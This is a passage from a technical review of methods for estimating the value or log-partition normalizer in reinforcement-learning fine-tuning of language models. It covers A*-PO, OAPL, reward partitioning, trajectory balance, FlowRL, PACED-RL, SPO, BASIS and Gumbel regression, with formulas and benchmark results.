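A*-PO takes much less time than the other methods. It also uses much less memory than PPO and REBEL, but only negligibly less than GRPO. With smaller models it was about as accurate as the others, scoring 57.8% against a best of 58.0% at 1.5 billion parameters and 66.2% against 67.0% at 3 billion. In a test of long reasoning, with up to 16,384 tokens of context, it averaged 21.6% on four sets of competition problems, compared with 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO. It took 49 hours, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO.

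#### The stored value is not V*

A*-PO estimates the value with τ = 0.5 in its first stage and uses τ = 0.001 in the second-stage loss. Brantley and colleagues chose the larger τ for a smoother estimate. But the normalizer for the second-stage loss is V* at τ = 0.001, which is very different from V* at τ = 0.5.

| Success rate of the reference | V* at τ = 0.5 (A*-PO's target) | V* at τ = 0.001 (needed by the loss) |
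|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.997 |

On the harder problem, a zero residual would require each correct solution to become e^861 times as likely as under the reference. No policy can satisfy this for all correct solutions. The method still works because each solution is sampled from the current policy, so an error in the value does not bias the policy's average update. The stored number acts as an ordinary baseline, so A*-PO's good results provide little evidence about how accurately the normalizer must be known when the data are off-policy.

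Accuracy improved as Brantley and colleagues raised the baseline by lowering the first-stage τ from infinity, where the estimate is the reference's mean reward, toward 1/8. This is probably because the policy soon outperforms the reference, so a baseline fixed at the reference's mean reward becomes increasingly too low. Accuracy also rose with the number of samples, N, and levelled off at about N = 8.

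Eight samples often miss rare successes. On a problem that the reference model solves 5% of the time, all eight fail in 66% of cases, so the estimated value is 0. Brantley and colleagues tried removing every problem with eight failures, which cut training time by 28% and gave the highest accuracy of any setting in that comparison. Because eight samples can miss rare successes, this also removes many problems that the model could sometimes solve.

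Their theory covers the version with a single τ. The part of the bound that comes from estimating V* grows with the square root of

min( e^(1/τ) − 1, 1/v )

where v is the reference's lowest success rate on any problem, and it shrinks as N^(−1/4). At τ = 0.1 and v = 0.05, the minimum is 20 instead of 22,025, which is the advantage of 0/1 ratings again. The slow rate is less encouraging, since halving this part of the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

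### OAPL: reusing old responses

A*-PO generates a fresh response for every update. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. Large training systems use one program to generate text and another to compute gradients. The generating program often runs an older copy of the model, and the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same text even when their weights are identical. So the data are off-policy even if the developer didn't intend it. Common fixes reweight each token by a probability ratio or discard the worst mismatches.

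Ritter and colleagues instead make the old copy the reference policy. In each round of their method, OAPL (optimal advantage-based policy optimization with lagged inference policy), the old copy writes eight responses to each prompt, and the trainer uses their ratings to estimate V* for that copy. The trainer then minimizes the squared residual on all eight, with log-ratios measured against the old copy. After L updates, it replaces the old copy with the trained model and deletes the stored data, so no estimate mixes responses from two policies.

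On competition mathematics, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and L = 50, OAPL was more accurate than GRPO with reweighting on all three test sets, and it remained stable at L = 100. GRPO's data were never more than one update old. GRPO's outputs also lost most of their variety during training, while OAPL's did not. OAPL's average lead persisted with up to 256 attempts per problem.

In the programming experiment, Ritter and colleagues generated eight responses to every prompt used to train DeepCoder, an open 14-billion-parameter model trained with a variant of GRPO, and dropped the prompts with no correct response. They trained the model DeepCoder started from on this fixed set for about 400 updates, then generated new responses to 4,000 of the prompts and trained on those for four more passes. The resulting model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder on 279 LiveCodeBench problems.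 Its training used about 200,000 generated responses, compared with 650,000 for DeepCoder, or 580,000 if DeepCoder's shorter early responses are counted as half. The comparison slightly favours OAPL, because the reported model is the checkpoint, out of four, that scored best on the benchmark itself, and Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6%.

This is stronger evidence for off-policy regression than A*-PO provides, since hundreds of updates used responses from a single old policy. But it is weak evidence about the exact normalizer, because OAPL estimates the value at τ = 1 and uses τ = 0.001 in the loss. When half the responses are correct, it subtracts 0.62 instead of 0.999, the correct value for τ = 0.001. At that τ, making a correct response 22,000 times as likely reduces its residual only from 0.38 to 0.37. The squared penalty therefore hardly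 restrains the policy, and the limited number of updates per round probably restrains it more.

OAPL also uses the same responses to estimate the value and train the policy, whereas A*-PO keeps them separate. If all eight responses to a prompt have the same rating, the estimated value equals that rating and every first residual is zero. With only one response per prompt, this would happen on every prompt. Ritter and colleagues say that group estimates avoid the overhead of DRO's value network, but they did not run DRO.

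### Reward partitioning and its one-response limit

A*-PO and OAPL need new responses and a way to rate them. RPO, by Faye and colleagues, uses only logged data. It replaces Z(x) with the sum of π_ref·exp(r/τ) over the logged responses to the prompt, so their target probabilities add up to 1.

This sum is far smaller than Z(x) because it leaves out nearly all possible text. If each logged response has a probability of 10^−30, the value at τ = 1 is near −68 instead of within the range of the ratings. Every logged response then has a large positive residual, so the model mostly learns to imitate the logged responses. Ratings affect only how probability is divided among those responses, and differences in length can outweigh them. Suppose the reference gives every token a probability of 0.5, and one response has 100 tokens while another has 110. The shorter one is 1,024 times as likely under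 the reference. At τ = 1, its target probability is 99.7% even if its rating is one standard deviation lower.

Faye and colleagues reran DRO on three Flan-T5 models. They report how often two judges, a Mistral model and a Llama model, preferred RPO's responses to those of DRO and a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline.

| Judge and opponent | 77M | 783M | 2.85B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RPO against SFT | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.0% |
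| Mistral, RPO against DRO | 84.0% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama, RPO against SFT | 63.7% | 73.0% | 68.4% |
| Llama, RPO against DRO | 65.3% | 74.8% | 67.2% |

RPO beat DRO about as often as it beat SFT, which suggests that the rerun DRO models were no better than the SFT baseline. In the original experiments, DRO-V won around 80% of comparisons with its starting model. The reruns used the same τ and learning rate but a different optimizer, and Faye and colleagues don't report tuning the baselines. RPO's high win rates against DRO may therefore be due more to a poor rerun of DRO than to a weakness of learned values. RPO also did better on BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure word overlap with highly rated answers from the dataset, but a method that imitates the dataset should do well on those anyway.

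A later version of the paper adds models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tests with noisy ratings. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered the Llama model's win rate over its SFT baseline, as judged by GPT-4o, only from 89.6% to 83.7%. Faye and colleagues interpret this as robustness. In the first version they scaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1, and if they did so here, the strongest noise varied as much as the ratings themselves. Because the model kept most of its advantage despite that noise, the method is probably learning more from the texts than from the ratings.

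With one response per prompt, the rating cancels, as noted earlier. RPO's loss is half the squared difference between the log-ratio and (r − V̂)/τ, where V̂ is the estimated value. With a single term in the sum, (r − V̂)/τ equals −log π_ref(y|x), and the loss becomes

½·( log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) + log π_ref(y|x) )² = ½·( log π(y|x) )²

This loss no longer contains the reference policy or the rating. Its gradient is that of ordinary imitation multiplied by −log π(y|x), so a response with a probability of 10^−30 gets a gradient 69 times as large as in ordinary imitation.

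Faye and colleagues present RPO as a method for single rated responses, but they state in the later version of the paper that the method relies on several responses per prompt and performs worse when there are too few.

### The missing ratings

QRPO needs scores for at least one reference response besides the training response. A*-PO and OAPL need about eight rated responses per prompt, and RPO needs at least two in the log. Users cannot easily provide these extra ratings. At the 0.6% rating rate on Google's Cider Chat, collecting eight ratings for one prompt would require answering it about 1,300 times, and most real prompts occur once.

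A reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could rate new responses instead, as ArmoRM did for QRPO. If it supplies both the rating in the residual and the ratings used to compute the normalizer, any error that depends only on the prompt shifts both equally and cancels. Errors that depend on the response remain, and the policy learns from predicted ratings instead of users' actual ratings.

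A method that keeps the users' own ratings has to predict the value from other prompts, as DRO-V and later predictors trained on single ratings do. Faye and colleagues suggest learning an approximation of V̂ when there are too few logged responses, but this would bring back the value network that RPO was designed to remove.

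## Learned, batch-estimated and mean-reward normalizers in reasoning training, 2025 to 2026

A learned normalizer is easy to compare with its alternatives on mathematics and programming problems, because a program can check any number of answers to the same problem. Since 2025, several teams have trained language models on such problems with a squared loss called trajectory balance, which is DRO's loss in different notation. Some learn the normalizer with a network, some estimate it from a group of responses, and some replace it with the group's mean reward.

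### Trajectory balance

Trajectory balance comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets). These build objects such as molecules step by step, and aim to produce each finished object y with a probability proportional to a positive reward R(y). One can picture water: a total flow Z enters at the empty object, divides at every choice, and should reach each finished object in the amount R(y). As Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *FlowRL*, every path to a finished object must then satisfy

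Z·∏ P_F(next state | state) = R(y)·∏ P_B(state | next state)

P_F is the policy. P_B is the share of the flow into a state that comes from each possible previous state. It matters for molecules because a chemist can assemble the same molecule in different orders. A text written from left to right has only one previous state at each point, the same text without its last token, so every P_B is 1. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *GFLOWPO* that the objective then reduces to path consistency learning.

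If R(y) is π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/τ), the condition becomes Z(x)·π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/τ), the formula for the tilted optimum. Taking logarithms and squaring the violation gives the loss

( log Z(x) + log-ratio − r(x,y)/τ )²

Multiplying the bracket by −τ turns it into DRO's residual, with V(x) = τ·log Z(x).

The change of units also removes the imbalance in learning speed that DRO-V's rescaling was meant to correct, because log Z and log π enter the loss in the same way.

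### FlowRL: learning log Z

Zhu and colleagues present their method, FlowRL, as a shift from maximizing reward to matching a distribution. For the KL-regularized objective these are the same, since J(π) equals V*(x) − τ·KL(π‖π*), so the shift is real only relative to training with little or no penalty. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, point out that on fresh responses the squared loss has the gradient of KL(π‖π*), and models trained on that divergence tend to settle on a few of the target's most likely regions. This may limit the variety of solutions that Zhu and colleagues expect from matching. Fawkes and Hartford show that other convex functions of the residual keep the same optimum and correspond to other divergences, some of which lead the model to spread probability more widely.

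FlowRL predicts log Z with a three-layer network that starts from random weights. The input is the average of the language model's final-layer hidden states over the prompt's tokens, and the output is a single number. Training uses eight responses per problem. Zhu and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation, which gives r̂. They also divide the log-ratio by the response's length T, because sums over as many as 8,192 tokens made the gradients explode. The loss is

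w·( log Z(x) + log-ratio/T − 15·r̂ )²

where w is a clipped ratio between the response's probability under the current policy and under the slightly older policy that wrote it.

These changes leave the log Z network with almost nothing to predict, because the group mean already corrects for a problem's difficulty. If the weights w are close to 1, the best-fit log Z is the average of 15·r̂ − log-ratio/T over a prompt's responses. The r̂ in each group average zero by construction, so the best-fit log Z is zero for every prompt while the policy still matches the reference. If the policy later makes the tokens of its responses 1.1 times as likely as the reference does, the best-fit log Z is about −0.1. By comparison, the scaled rewards in a group with half its answers right are +15 and −15.

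The policy can't come close to the target either. If the reference gives each token a probability of 0.5 on average, log-ratio/T can't exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69. With log Z near zero, the residual on a correct answer can fall only from 15 to about 14.3. FlowRL therefore behaves much like a policy gradient with a group baseline.

Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, it nevertheless did well:

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
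|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 23.0% | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 22.7% | 43.3% | 38.3% | 48.4% |

FlowRL also scored highest on three programming benchmarks, and GPT-4o-mini rated its solutions as nearly twice as diverse as PPO's. On the AMC 2023 problems, FlowRL scored lower than both PPO and GRPO at both model sizes. Removing the weight w lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 26.7%, a drop much larger than FlowRL's lead over GRPO. Zhu and colleagues also varied the factor of 15, but they did not test FlowRL without the learned log Z.

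In *Beyond Normalization*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced FlowRL's learned log Z with an estimate from the group on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and FlowRL learned faster and became more accurate. Their FlowRL runs, with responses limited to 3,072 tokens, also scored below GRPO, averaging 27.1% against 29.1% with the small model and 36.5% against 37.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Group-centred rewards leave the log Z network so little to contribute that its errors may have outweighed its benefit. Those errors can do harm even on fresh responses, because of the division by length. The experiment is a poor test of whether a network can predict a normalizer that varies between prompts.

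### The learned value as a success rate

Kim and colleagues' own method, PACED-RL, gives the network more to do. The rewards are plain 0 and 1, and the loss measures log-ratios against π_old, the policy that wrote the current responses. Because π_old also serves as the reference, the best-fit value is the mean reward plus a KL term:

V(x) = E_old[ r − τ·log( π(y|x)/π_old(y|x) ) ] = p_old(x) + τ·KL(π_old‖π)

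Here p_old(x) is the model's success rate on the problem. The KL term is zero at the start of each step, and Kim and colleagues found that τ·KL averaged less than 0.004 throughout training. They drop the term and treat V(x) as a success rate.

V(x) in PACED-RL is the best-fit value, although the paper describes it as the optimal partition function. The method works only because the two differ. At the paper's τ of 0.05, the exact V* is 0.85 for a success rate of 5%, 0.97 for 50% and 0.99 for 90%. PACED-RL selects problems with a value near 0.5, which under the exact V* would be problems that the model solves about once in 22,000 attempts.

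Before each step, PACED-RL's network predicts the success rate on every problem in the training set, and the trainer selects the problems closest to 50%, where rewards vary most and so give the most information about which responses are better. This takes at most 0.11 seconds, in steps that last five minutes or more. PACED-RL also stores correct responses to the problems whose success rates it predicted worst, and trains on them again.

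The table compares it with other ways of choosing problems. Dynamic sampling generates extra responses and drops problems whose responses are all correct or all wrong. LILO generates four times as many responses as GRPO and keeps the problems with success rates closest to 50%. MoPPS predicts each problem's success rate from its own past results. The accuracies are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

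| Method | Responses generated, relative to GRPO | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 29.1% | 37.2% |
| FlowRL | 1 | 27.1% | 36.5% |
| MoPPS | 1 | 30.4% | 38.6% |
| Dynamic sampling | 2 to 2.5 | 31.2% | 39.4% |
| LILO | 4 | 31.2% | 40.1% |
| PACED-RL | 1 | 32.1% | 40.1% |

PACED-RL matches or beats LILO with a quarter as many responses. Its largest reported gains are on the AIME 2024 competition problems, where its accuracy was 29.1% higher than GRPO's and 40.0% higher than FlowRL's in relative terms. Kim and colleagues attribute these gains to the 7-billion-parameter model, but their results show them for the smaller model, which scored 13.3% with PACED-RL, 10.3% with GRPO and 9.5% with FlowRL.

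Without the stored responses, the small model averaged 30.2%, about the same as with MoPPS. So selecting problems by the learned value worked roughly as well as selecting them by their past results. PACED-RL also outperformed the version of FlowRL that uses the group estimate, and Kim and colleagues conclude that learning the normalizer works better than estimating it. But only PACED-RL selects problems and reuses responses, so the normalizer may not account for the whole difference.

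The accuracy of the predictions matters more for single-response data. After about 20 steps, the correlation between predicted and observed success rates stayed above 0.5 on randomly chosen training problems. Most of these problems were new to the network, since the small model's run used only 10,695 of about 40,000 in 150 steps. A small network can therefore learn something about difficulty from other prompts, as DRO-V requires. It was less good at distinguishing similarly worded problems. When one of two such problems was much harder, it identified the harder one in 65% to 70% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

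### Estimating log Z from a group

The group estimate is called VarGrad. For K responses to the same prompt, it averages the terms that the best-fit value averages:

log Ẑ(x) = (1/K)·Σ_i [ r(x,y_i)/τ − log( π(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x) ) ]

Substituting this estimate into the squared loss leaves the variance across the group, so no value network is needed. Unlike the estimates that average exp(r/τ) over reference samples, VarGrad does not depend on rare, highly rated responses. But like the best-fit value, its estimate equals the true log Z only at the optimum.

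*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) uses VarGrad so that generation and training can run at the same time. Several processors generate responses with slightly outdated copies of the model and add them to a shared store, while another trains on the stored responses without waiting. Each update uses 20 responses per prompt because a loss on whole responses has noisy gradients.

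On the GSM8K mathematics problems, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.3% to an average of 54.6% over three runs, in 82 minutes on four GPUs. An asynchronous version of DPO was 1.8 points less accurate and took 1.5 times as long. The only method with comparable accuracy, VinePPO, took nearly 50 times as long. For summarizing Reddit posts, a 410-million-parameter model matched PPO's win rate of 86%.

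In theory the loss can use responses from any policy, but the age of the data still affected results. On the summarization task, Bartoldson and colleagues varied the share of training data that came from the most recent exchange between the processors. The win rate was 80% when that share was 60%, 82% at 50%, and 67% at 40%. GSM8K was more sensitive to the age of the data, and the main runs on it drew 95% of their data from responses at most three updates old. These results support training on slightly outdated responses, but don't show that the method can learn from a fixed log. Bartoldson and colleagues also did not compare VarGrad with a learned log Z.

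Cho and colleagues tried both learning log Z and estimating it from each batch with VarGrad. In their method, GFlowPO, a language model writes instructions for a second model, and the reward depends on how many training examples the second model answers correctly. They report that explicitly learning log Z was unstable, but give no measurements, and they use VarGrad instead. GFlowPO averaged 78.7% on six text-classification tasks, compared with 76.0% for the best alternative.

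This finding has limited bearing on a value network for user prompts. GFlowPO has only one input, a template that asks for an instruction, and it rewrites that template at every step of a 200-step run. Its log Z is therefore a single changing number, with no similar prompts to learn from. Because the batches are small, GFlowPO also smooths log Z, keeping 99% of the old value and adding 1% of the new batch estimate at each step. This is the same as a gradient step on ½·(log Z − batch estimate)² with a learning rate of 0.01. The stable version therefore also learns log Z, with a simpler update rule, and the instability probably came from how the earlier version was trained.

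### The mean reward in place of log Z

Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and K2 models use a still simpler substitute. Their training loss measures log-ratios against π_old and subtracts the group's mean reward in place of τ·log Z. Fawkes and Hartford note that this is VarGrad without the log-ratio terms. The two estimates are equal while π equals π_old, and the mean reward takes less compute because it doesn't require the current policy's probabilities for the whole group. As π moves away from π_old, VarGrad's estimate rises above the mean reward, which doesn't change.

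The mean reward is also below V* whenever rewards differ. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, work out what the policy converges to. The earlier result for a value fixed at a wrong number leads to the same answer. Write u(y) for π(y|x)/π_old(y|x), and g for the average residual at the end of training. Since π_old is both the reference and the source of the data,

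r(x,y) − V(x) − τ·log u(y) = g·u(y)

Xu and colleagues solve this for u with the Lambert W function, the inverse of w·exp(w). They also show that the solution maximizes a different objective:

E_π[ r(x,y) ] − τ·KL(π‖π_old) − (g/2)·χ²(π‖π_old)

The χ² divergence is the average of (u − 1)² over responses from π_old, and it penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily than KL does. The value error therefore acts as a second penalty, with a strength that training sets automatically. For 0/1 rewards with success rate p, g approaches p·(1 − p) as τ approaches zero, so this penalty remains even when the KL penalty is almost zero.

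The added penalty slows progress most on hard problems. Moving all probability onto correct responses gives a χ² of (1 − p)/p, where p is the success rate, so for small τ the penalty is about (1 − p)²/2. This is 0.13 when p is 50% and 0.45 when p is 5%. Solving the equation numerically gives the success rate after one complete round of training, assuming unlimited data.

| Success rate before | τ | After, with the exact V* | After, with the mean reward |
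|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 5% | 1 | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| 50% | 0.1 | above 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 99.9% | 57% |

Only the last row shows a serious distortion. In Kimi-style training, even that distortion is temporary, because the new policy becomes π_old for the next round. A second round would raise the success rate from 57% to above 99%.

#### Why the less accurate value can work better

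The exact V* is hard to estimate from a small group of responses. Xu and colleagues analyse estimates that, in a group of 16, use the other 15 responses. For a problem with a 5% success rate and τ = 0.1, none of those 15 is correct in 46% of cases, and the estimate of V* is 0. If one is correct, the estimate rises to 0.73, and the target probability of a wrong response falls from its old value to 0.0007 times that value. With the mean reward as the baseline, the estimate rises only from 0 to 0.07, and the target falls to 0.51 times the old probability.

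According to their bounds, the mean reward has the smaller error when successes are rare and a group has fewer than about 1/p responses, while the exact normalizer has the smaller error with larger groups. The mean reward's advantage is also limited to wrong responses. For correct ones, its target is systematically too high, and only the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 constrains the policy.

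In the experiments, each batch contained 16 responses to each of 512 problems and was used for 16 updates. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. GSPO is a version of GRPO that reweights whole responses to correct for outdated data.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen3, 30B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Policy gradient on fresh responses | 18.5% | – |
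| Mean reward | 17.6% to 19.6% | 42.6% to 44.0% |

The ranges cover different values of τ. The mean-reward method was about as accurate as training on fresh responses and 4.5 times as fast per token, because it reused each large batch for many updates. With the larger model, it only tied with GSPO. Training with an estimated log-partition value was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much larger τ.

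The added χ² penalty probably explains little of the 7-billion-parameter result. Xu and colleagues used rewards of 1 and −1 with τ between 0.005 and 0.02, equivalent to τ between 0.0025 and 0.01 with rewards of 1 and 0. At those values, one complete round would bring even a 5% success rate above 99% with either baseline. The steadier estimate and the limited number of updates per batch are more likely explanations. The results still show that large-scale reasoning training can work without an accurate normalizer if it keeps collecting new responses.

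### When the group has one response

VarGrad includes each response in its own group average, so with K responses per prompt the residual is (K − 1)/K times as large as it would be with an average over the other responses. This hardly matters when K = 20, but when K = 1 the residual is zero and the policy learns nothing. The group's mean reward has the same problem at the first update, when it equals the response's own rating, and so does FlowRL's r̂, which is zero for a group of one. Of these methods, only a prediction from the prompt, as in PACED-RL, can still provide a baseline when K = 1.

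PACED-RL's loss for the value network does not require several responses to the same prompt. One response to each of eight problems is usually more informative about how success depends on the prompt than eight responses to one problem. However, the network predicts the success rate of a recent policy. A counterpart trained on a user log would predict the average rating, which is easier to learn than V* because it does not change as the policy trains.

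The distortion from using the average rating depends on where the responses came from. If they were logged from another model μ, the added penalty becomes (g/2)·χ²(π‖μ), which pulls the policy toward μ, while the KL penalty pulls it toward the reference. A fixed log also rules out a second round, so the policy keeps any distortion from the first.

Sparse coverage also changes the distortion. The 57% in the table assumes that training covers every possible response. If the logged responses are rare texts, the average rating gives approved responses the 13,000-fold target calculated earlier for the same approval rate and τ, and gives rejected responses a target of 0.61 times the reference probability instead of 0.0009 times. The policy would mostly imitate approved responses and learn little from rejected ones.

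## Training from one rollout per prompt, 2025 to 2026

Generating eight attempts at an agent's task takes much more compute than generating eight answers to a mathematics problem, because agents search the web, run programs and call other tools over many steps. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) cites agent sessions with more than 40 tool calls and up to 150,000 tokens of context. Several recent methods therefore generate only one attempt, or rollout, per prompt. Like training on user ratings, these methods need a baseline that does not come from a group of rollouts for the same prompt.

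### What a group costs

A trainer cannot compute a group's average until the slowest rollout finishes. Xu and Ding simulated agent tasks of varying length. In one group, most rollouts finished within 133 seconds, but the slowest took 508. Collecting 24 rollouts took 486 seconds with groups of eight and 112 seconds with independent rollouts, a speedup of 4.35 times. The independent strategy started 48 rollouts and kept the first 24 to finish. A trainer that always discarded the rest would learn mostly from short episodes, so a system that avoided this bias would gain less speed than in the simulation.

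Groups also waste rollouts, because the policy learns nothing when every reward in a group is the same. In Xu and Ding's GRPO run, the share of rollouts in such groups rose from about 60% to over 80%.

A third cost is less obvious. Suppose a trainer can afford B rollouts per step and generates m for each prompt. The variance of the average update is then

(variance within prompts + m·variance between prompts)/B

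Going from one rollout per prompt to eight multiplies the second part by eight, because the batch contains an eighth as many prompts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compares the two settings at the same B, and the batch with more prompts gives less noisy updates. The quality of the baseline cannot explain the difference, because both settings use baselines computed from separate rollouts. The paper's own method predicts the baseline from the policy's internal states, without a separate value network.

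### A running success rate for each prompt

Xu and Ding's single-stream policy optimization (SPO) stores an estimated success rate for every training problem and subtracts it from the reward. After each new attempt at a problem, SPO adds the outcome to the estimate and reduces the weight of older outcomes. The reduction is larger when the policy has changed more since its last attempt at that problem.

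For example, suppose a problem's estimated success rate is 50%, with a weight of eight outcomes. At its fastest rate of forgetting, SPO multiplies that weight by 0.875, leaving seven, and then adds the latest outcome. A success raises the estimate to 56% and a failure lowers it to 44%. The baseline is the estimate from before the attempt, so it is independent of the response. SPO also selects problems more often when their estimated success rate is close to 50%.

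For each problem, SPO stores the current policy's mean reward, not V*. This number is based only on attempts at that problem, so SPO starts by generating eight responses to every problem. Without them, early training was unstable and final accuracy was lower.

Xu and Ding trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could run Python code. Each SPO step used 2,048 problems with one response each, while each GRPO step used 256 problems with eight. On five sets of competition problems, the most common answer among 32 attempts was correct 63.8% of the time with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO. Average single-attempt accuracy was almost the same, at 56.0% and 55.7%. SPO's batches also held eight times as many problems, so its better majority answers may come as much from the variety of problems as from the baseline.

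In a smaller test on AIME 2025, SPO did better than A*-PO, whose stored value stays fixed during training. The result favours a baseline that is updated as the policy changes. But both methods learn from fresh responses, where an error in the baseline adds only noise, so the result is not evidence about which normalizer to use with a fixed log of responses.

### Using the rest of the batch

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, estimate the same quantity as SPO, the current policy's mean reward, but they update it with rewards from other problems. Each problem has an initial estimate V̂. For 0/1 rewards, their estimator simplifies to V̂ multiplied by a correction factor:

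c = Σ_j r_j/(1 − V̂_j) ÷ Σ_j V̂_j/(1 − V̂_j)

The sums run over the other problems in the batch. If the rewards are 10% higher than the initial estimates implied, estimates of 0.20 and 0.60 become 0.22 and 0.66. The batch is used to estimate how much the policy has improved overall, while the information about which problems are easy or hard comes entirely from V̂.

BASIS computes V̂ from 32 or 64 responses that the reference policy wrote to each problem before training. If a share p of them is correct, V̂ is the success rate of the tilted optimum:

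V̂ = p·e^(1/τ)/( 1 − p + p·e^(1/τ) )

At every step, BASIS picks the τ whose estimates best match the latest rewards. In the experiments, τ settled near 0.4. At this τ and p = 5%, V̂ is 0.39 and V* is 0.18, because V* also subtracts the KL penalty.

On an intermediate checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model, Gong and colleagues found that BASIS had a mean squared error 69% below that of the batch's mean reward. Its error was also lower than that of a group average over eight fresh responses, but that comparison does not count the stored responses BASIS uses. Raising the number of stored responses from 8 to 64 per problem cut the error by 55% to 59%.

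The next table gives the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on seven mathematics benchmarks after training with each of three policy-gradient methods. GPG is a simplified version of GRPO. BASIS ran for 150 steps and the others for 300.

| Method | Group of eight | One response, no baseline | One response, batch mean | One response, BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 19.2% | 43.1% | 47.3% |
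| GPG | 49.2% | 22.7% | 46.3% | 48.3% |
| GSPO | 50.2% | 45.8% | 49.5% | 48.1% |

Training with GRPO or GPG collapses without a good baseline. With GSPO, training works fairly well without any baseline, and the plain batch mean beats BASIS, though the batch-mean run had twice as many steps.

BASIS shortened training by more than seven hours compared with groups of eight. But it also requires 64 responses to each of 17,398 problems before training. That is 1.1 million responses, over 14 times the 76,800 generated during training. Gong and colleagues say that producing them takes a few hours on the same machine and that other experiments can reuse them. For a single run, this preparation cancels much of the time saved.

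SPO and BASIS both need several rated responses to a prompt before training on it, which a log of user ratings rarely contains.

### Predicting V* before training the policy

DRO-V trains a network alongside the policy to predict the value from the prompt alone. Zhang describes two ways to train such a network separately from the policy, as part of the KL-regularized policy optimization (KLPO) framework. KLPO uses the behaviour policy μ as the reference, so the logged responses come from the policy whose normalizer the network must predict.

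For 0/1 ratings, the network takes the prompt and the version of μ that answered it, and predicts the probability p of a thumbs-up. Training uses binary cross-entropy loss. The binary formula for V* then converts p into a value.

**Predicting the average exponential.** For other ratings with a known maximum M, the network learns to predict

exp( (r − M)/τ )

with a squared loss. If its prediction is m, the value is M + τ·log m. Subtracting M keeps the training targets between 0 and 1. Otherwise the target for a thumbs-up would be about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. Training a network on r itself would give the mean rating instead of V*.

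In both cases, Zhang fits the network on separate records to guard against memorization, then freezes it before training the policy. Before that training, a developer can also test the frozen network on new prompts. DRO-V does not allow this test of V*, because its value network's target changes with the policy.

Training a separate predictor places a stricter requirement on the data. DRO's regression works with responses from any policy that covers the reference, but a separate predictor trained on responses from μ learns the normalizer for μ rather than for the reference. Using μ as the reference fixes this mismatch only if the developer recorded μ's probabilities or kept the old model. If the developer pools ratings from several old models, the predictor learns a normalizer for the mixture, which may be wrong for every one of them.

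### Errors on hard prompts

At small τ, V* is very sensitive to rare successes. At τ = 0.1, approval rates of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.10 give values of about 0.31, 0.70 and 0.77. Underestimating a rate of 0.05 can therefore cause a much larger error in V* than overestimating it by a similar amount, and the choice of loss determines whether the network learns to avoid such underestimates.

Gumbel regression is a third way to fit the same quantity. It comes from Extreme Q-learning, which Garg and colleagues published in 2023 for learning from fixed datasets. The name refers to the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random draws and which the method assumes for its errors. With a rating in place of the predicted return, the loss is

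E_μ[ exp( (r − V)/τ ) − (r − V)/τ − 1 ]

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to V is zero when the average of exp((r − V)/τ) is 1. This gives V = τ·log E_μ[exp(r/τ)], whether or not the Gumbel assumption holds. An error of ε in V raises the expected loss by exp(−ε/τ) + ε/τ − 1, so the penalty grows exponentially when V is too low and linearly when it is too high.

The table compares the three losses on a prompt with a true approval rate of 5%, at τ = 0.1. The last three columns show how far each expected loss is above its minimum.

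| Predicted rate | Implied value | Target factor for a thumbs-up | Squared loss | Cross-entropy | Gumbel loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.31 | 957 | 0.0024 | 0.148 | 43 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.77 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.017 | 0.19 |

The squared loss penalizes the two errors almost equally, although one makes the target for an approved response 48 times too high and the other only halves it. Cross-entropy penalizes the first, more harmful error nine times as much as the second. The Gumbel loss penalizes it over 200 times as much, which better reflects the damage to the policy but also makes training volatile. With this loss, if V starts at 0, a thumbs-up produces a gradient about 1,160 times as large as it would at the correct value of 0.70.

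This volatility is a known problem. *Quantile Q-Learning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Extreme Q-learning is unstable and that its best τ varies across datasets. In 2024, Omura and colleagues tried to stabilize it by replacing the exponential with the first terms of its power series, but Gao and colleagues found that this variant can still be unstable and needs a hand-tuned τ.

Shortening the series also changes V. For the prompt above, keeping terms up to the second power gives 0.05, the mean rating, and keeping terms up to the fourth gives 0.34, about half the correct value of 0.70.

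Gao and colleagues instead estimate τ from the data. Under the Gumbel assumption, two percentiles of the predicted returns, roughly the 63rd and the 83rd, differ by 0.577·τ. A network can learn both percentiles without computing any exponential. They report matching or beating tuned competitors on simulated control tasks, using the same settings throughout.

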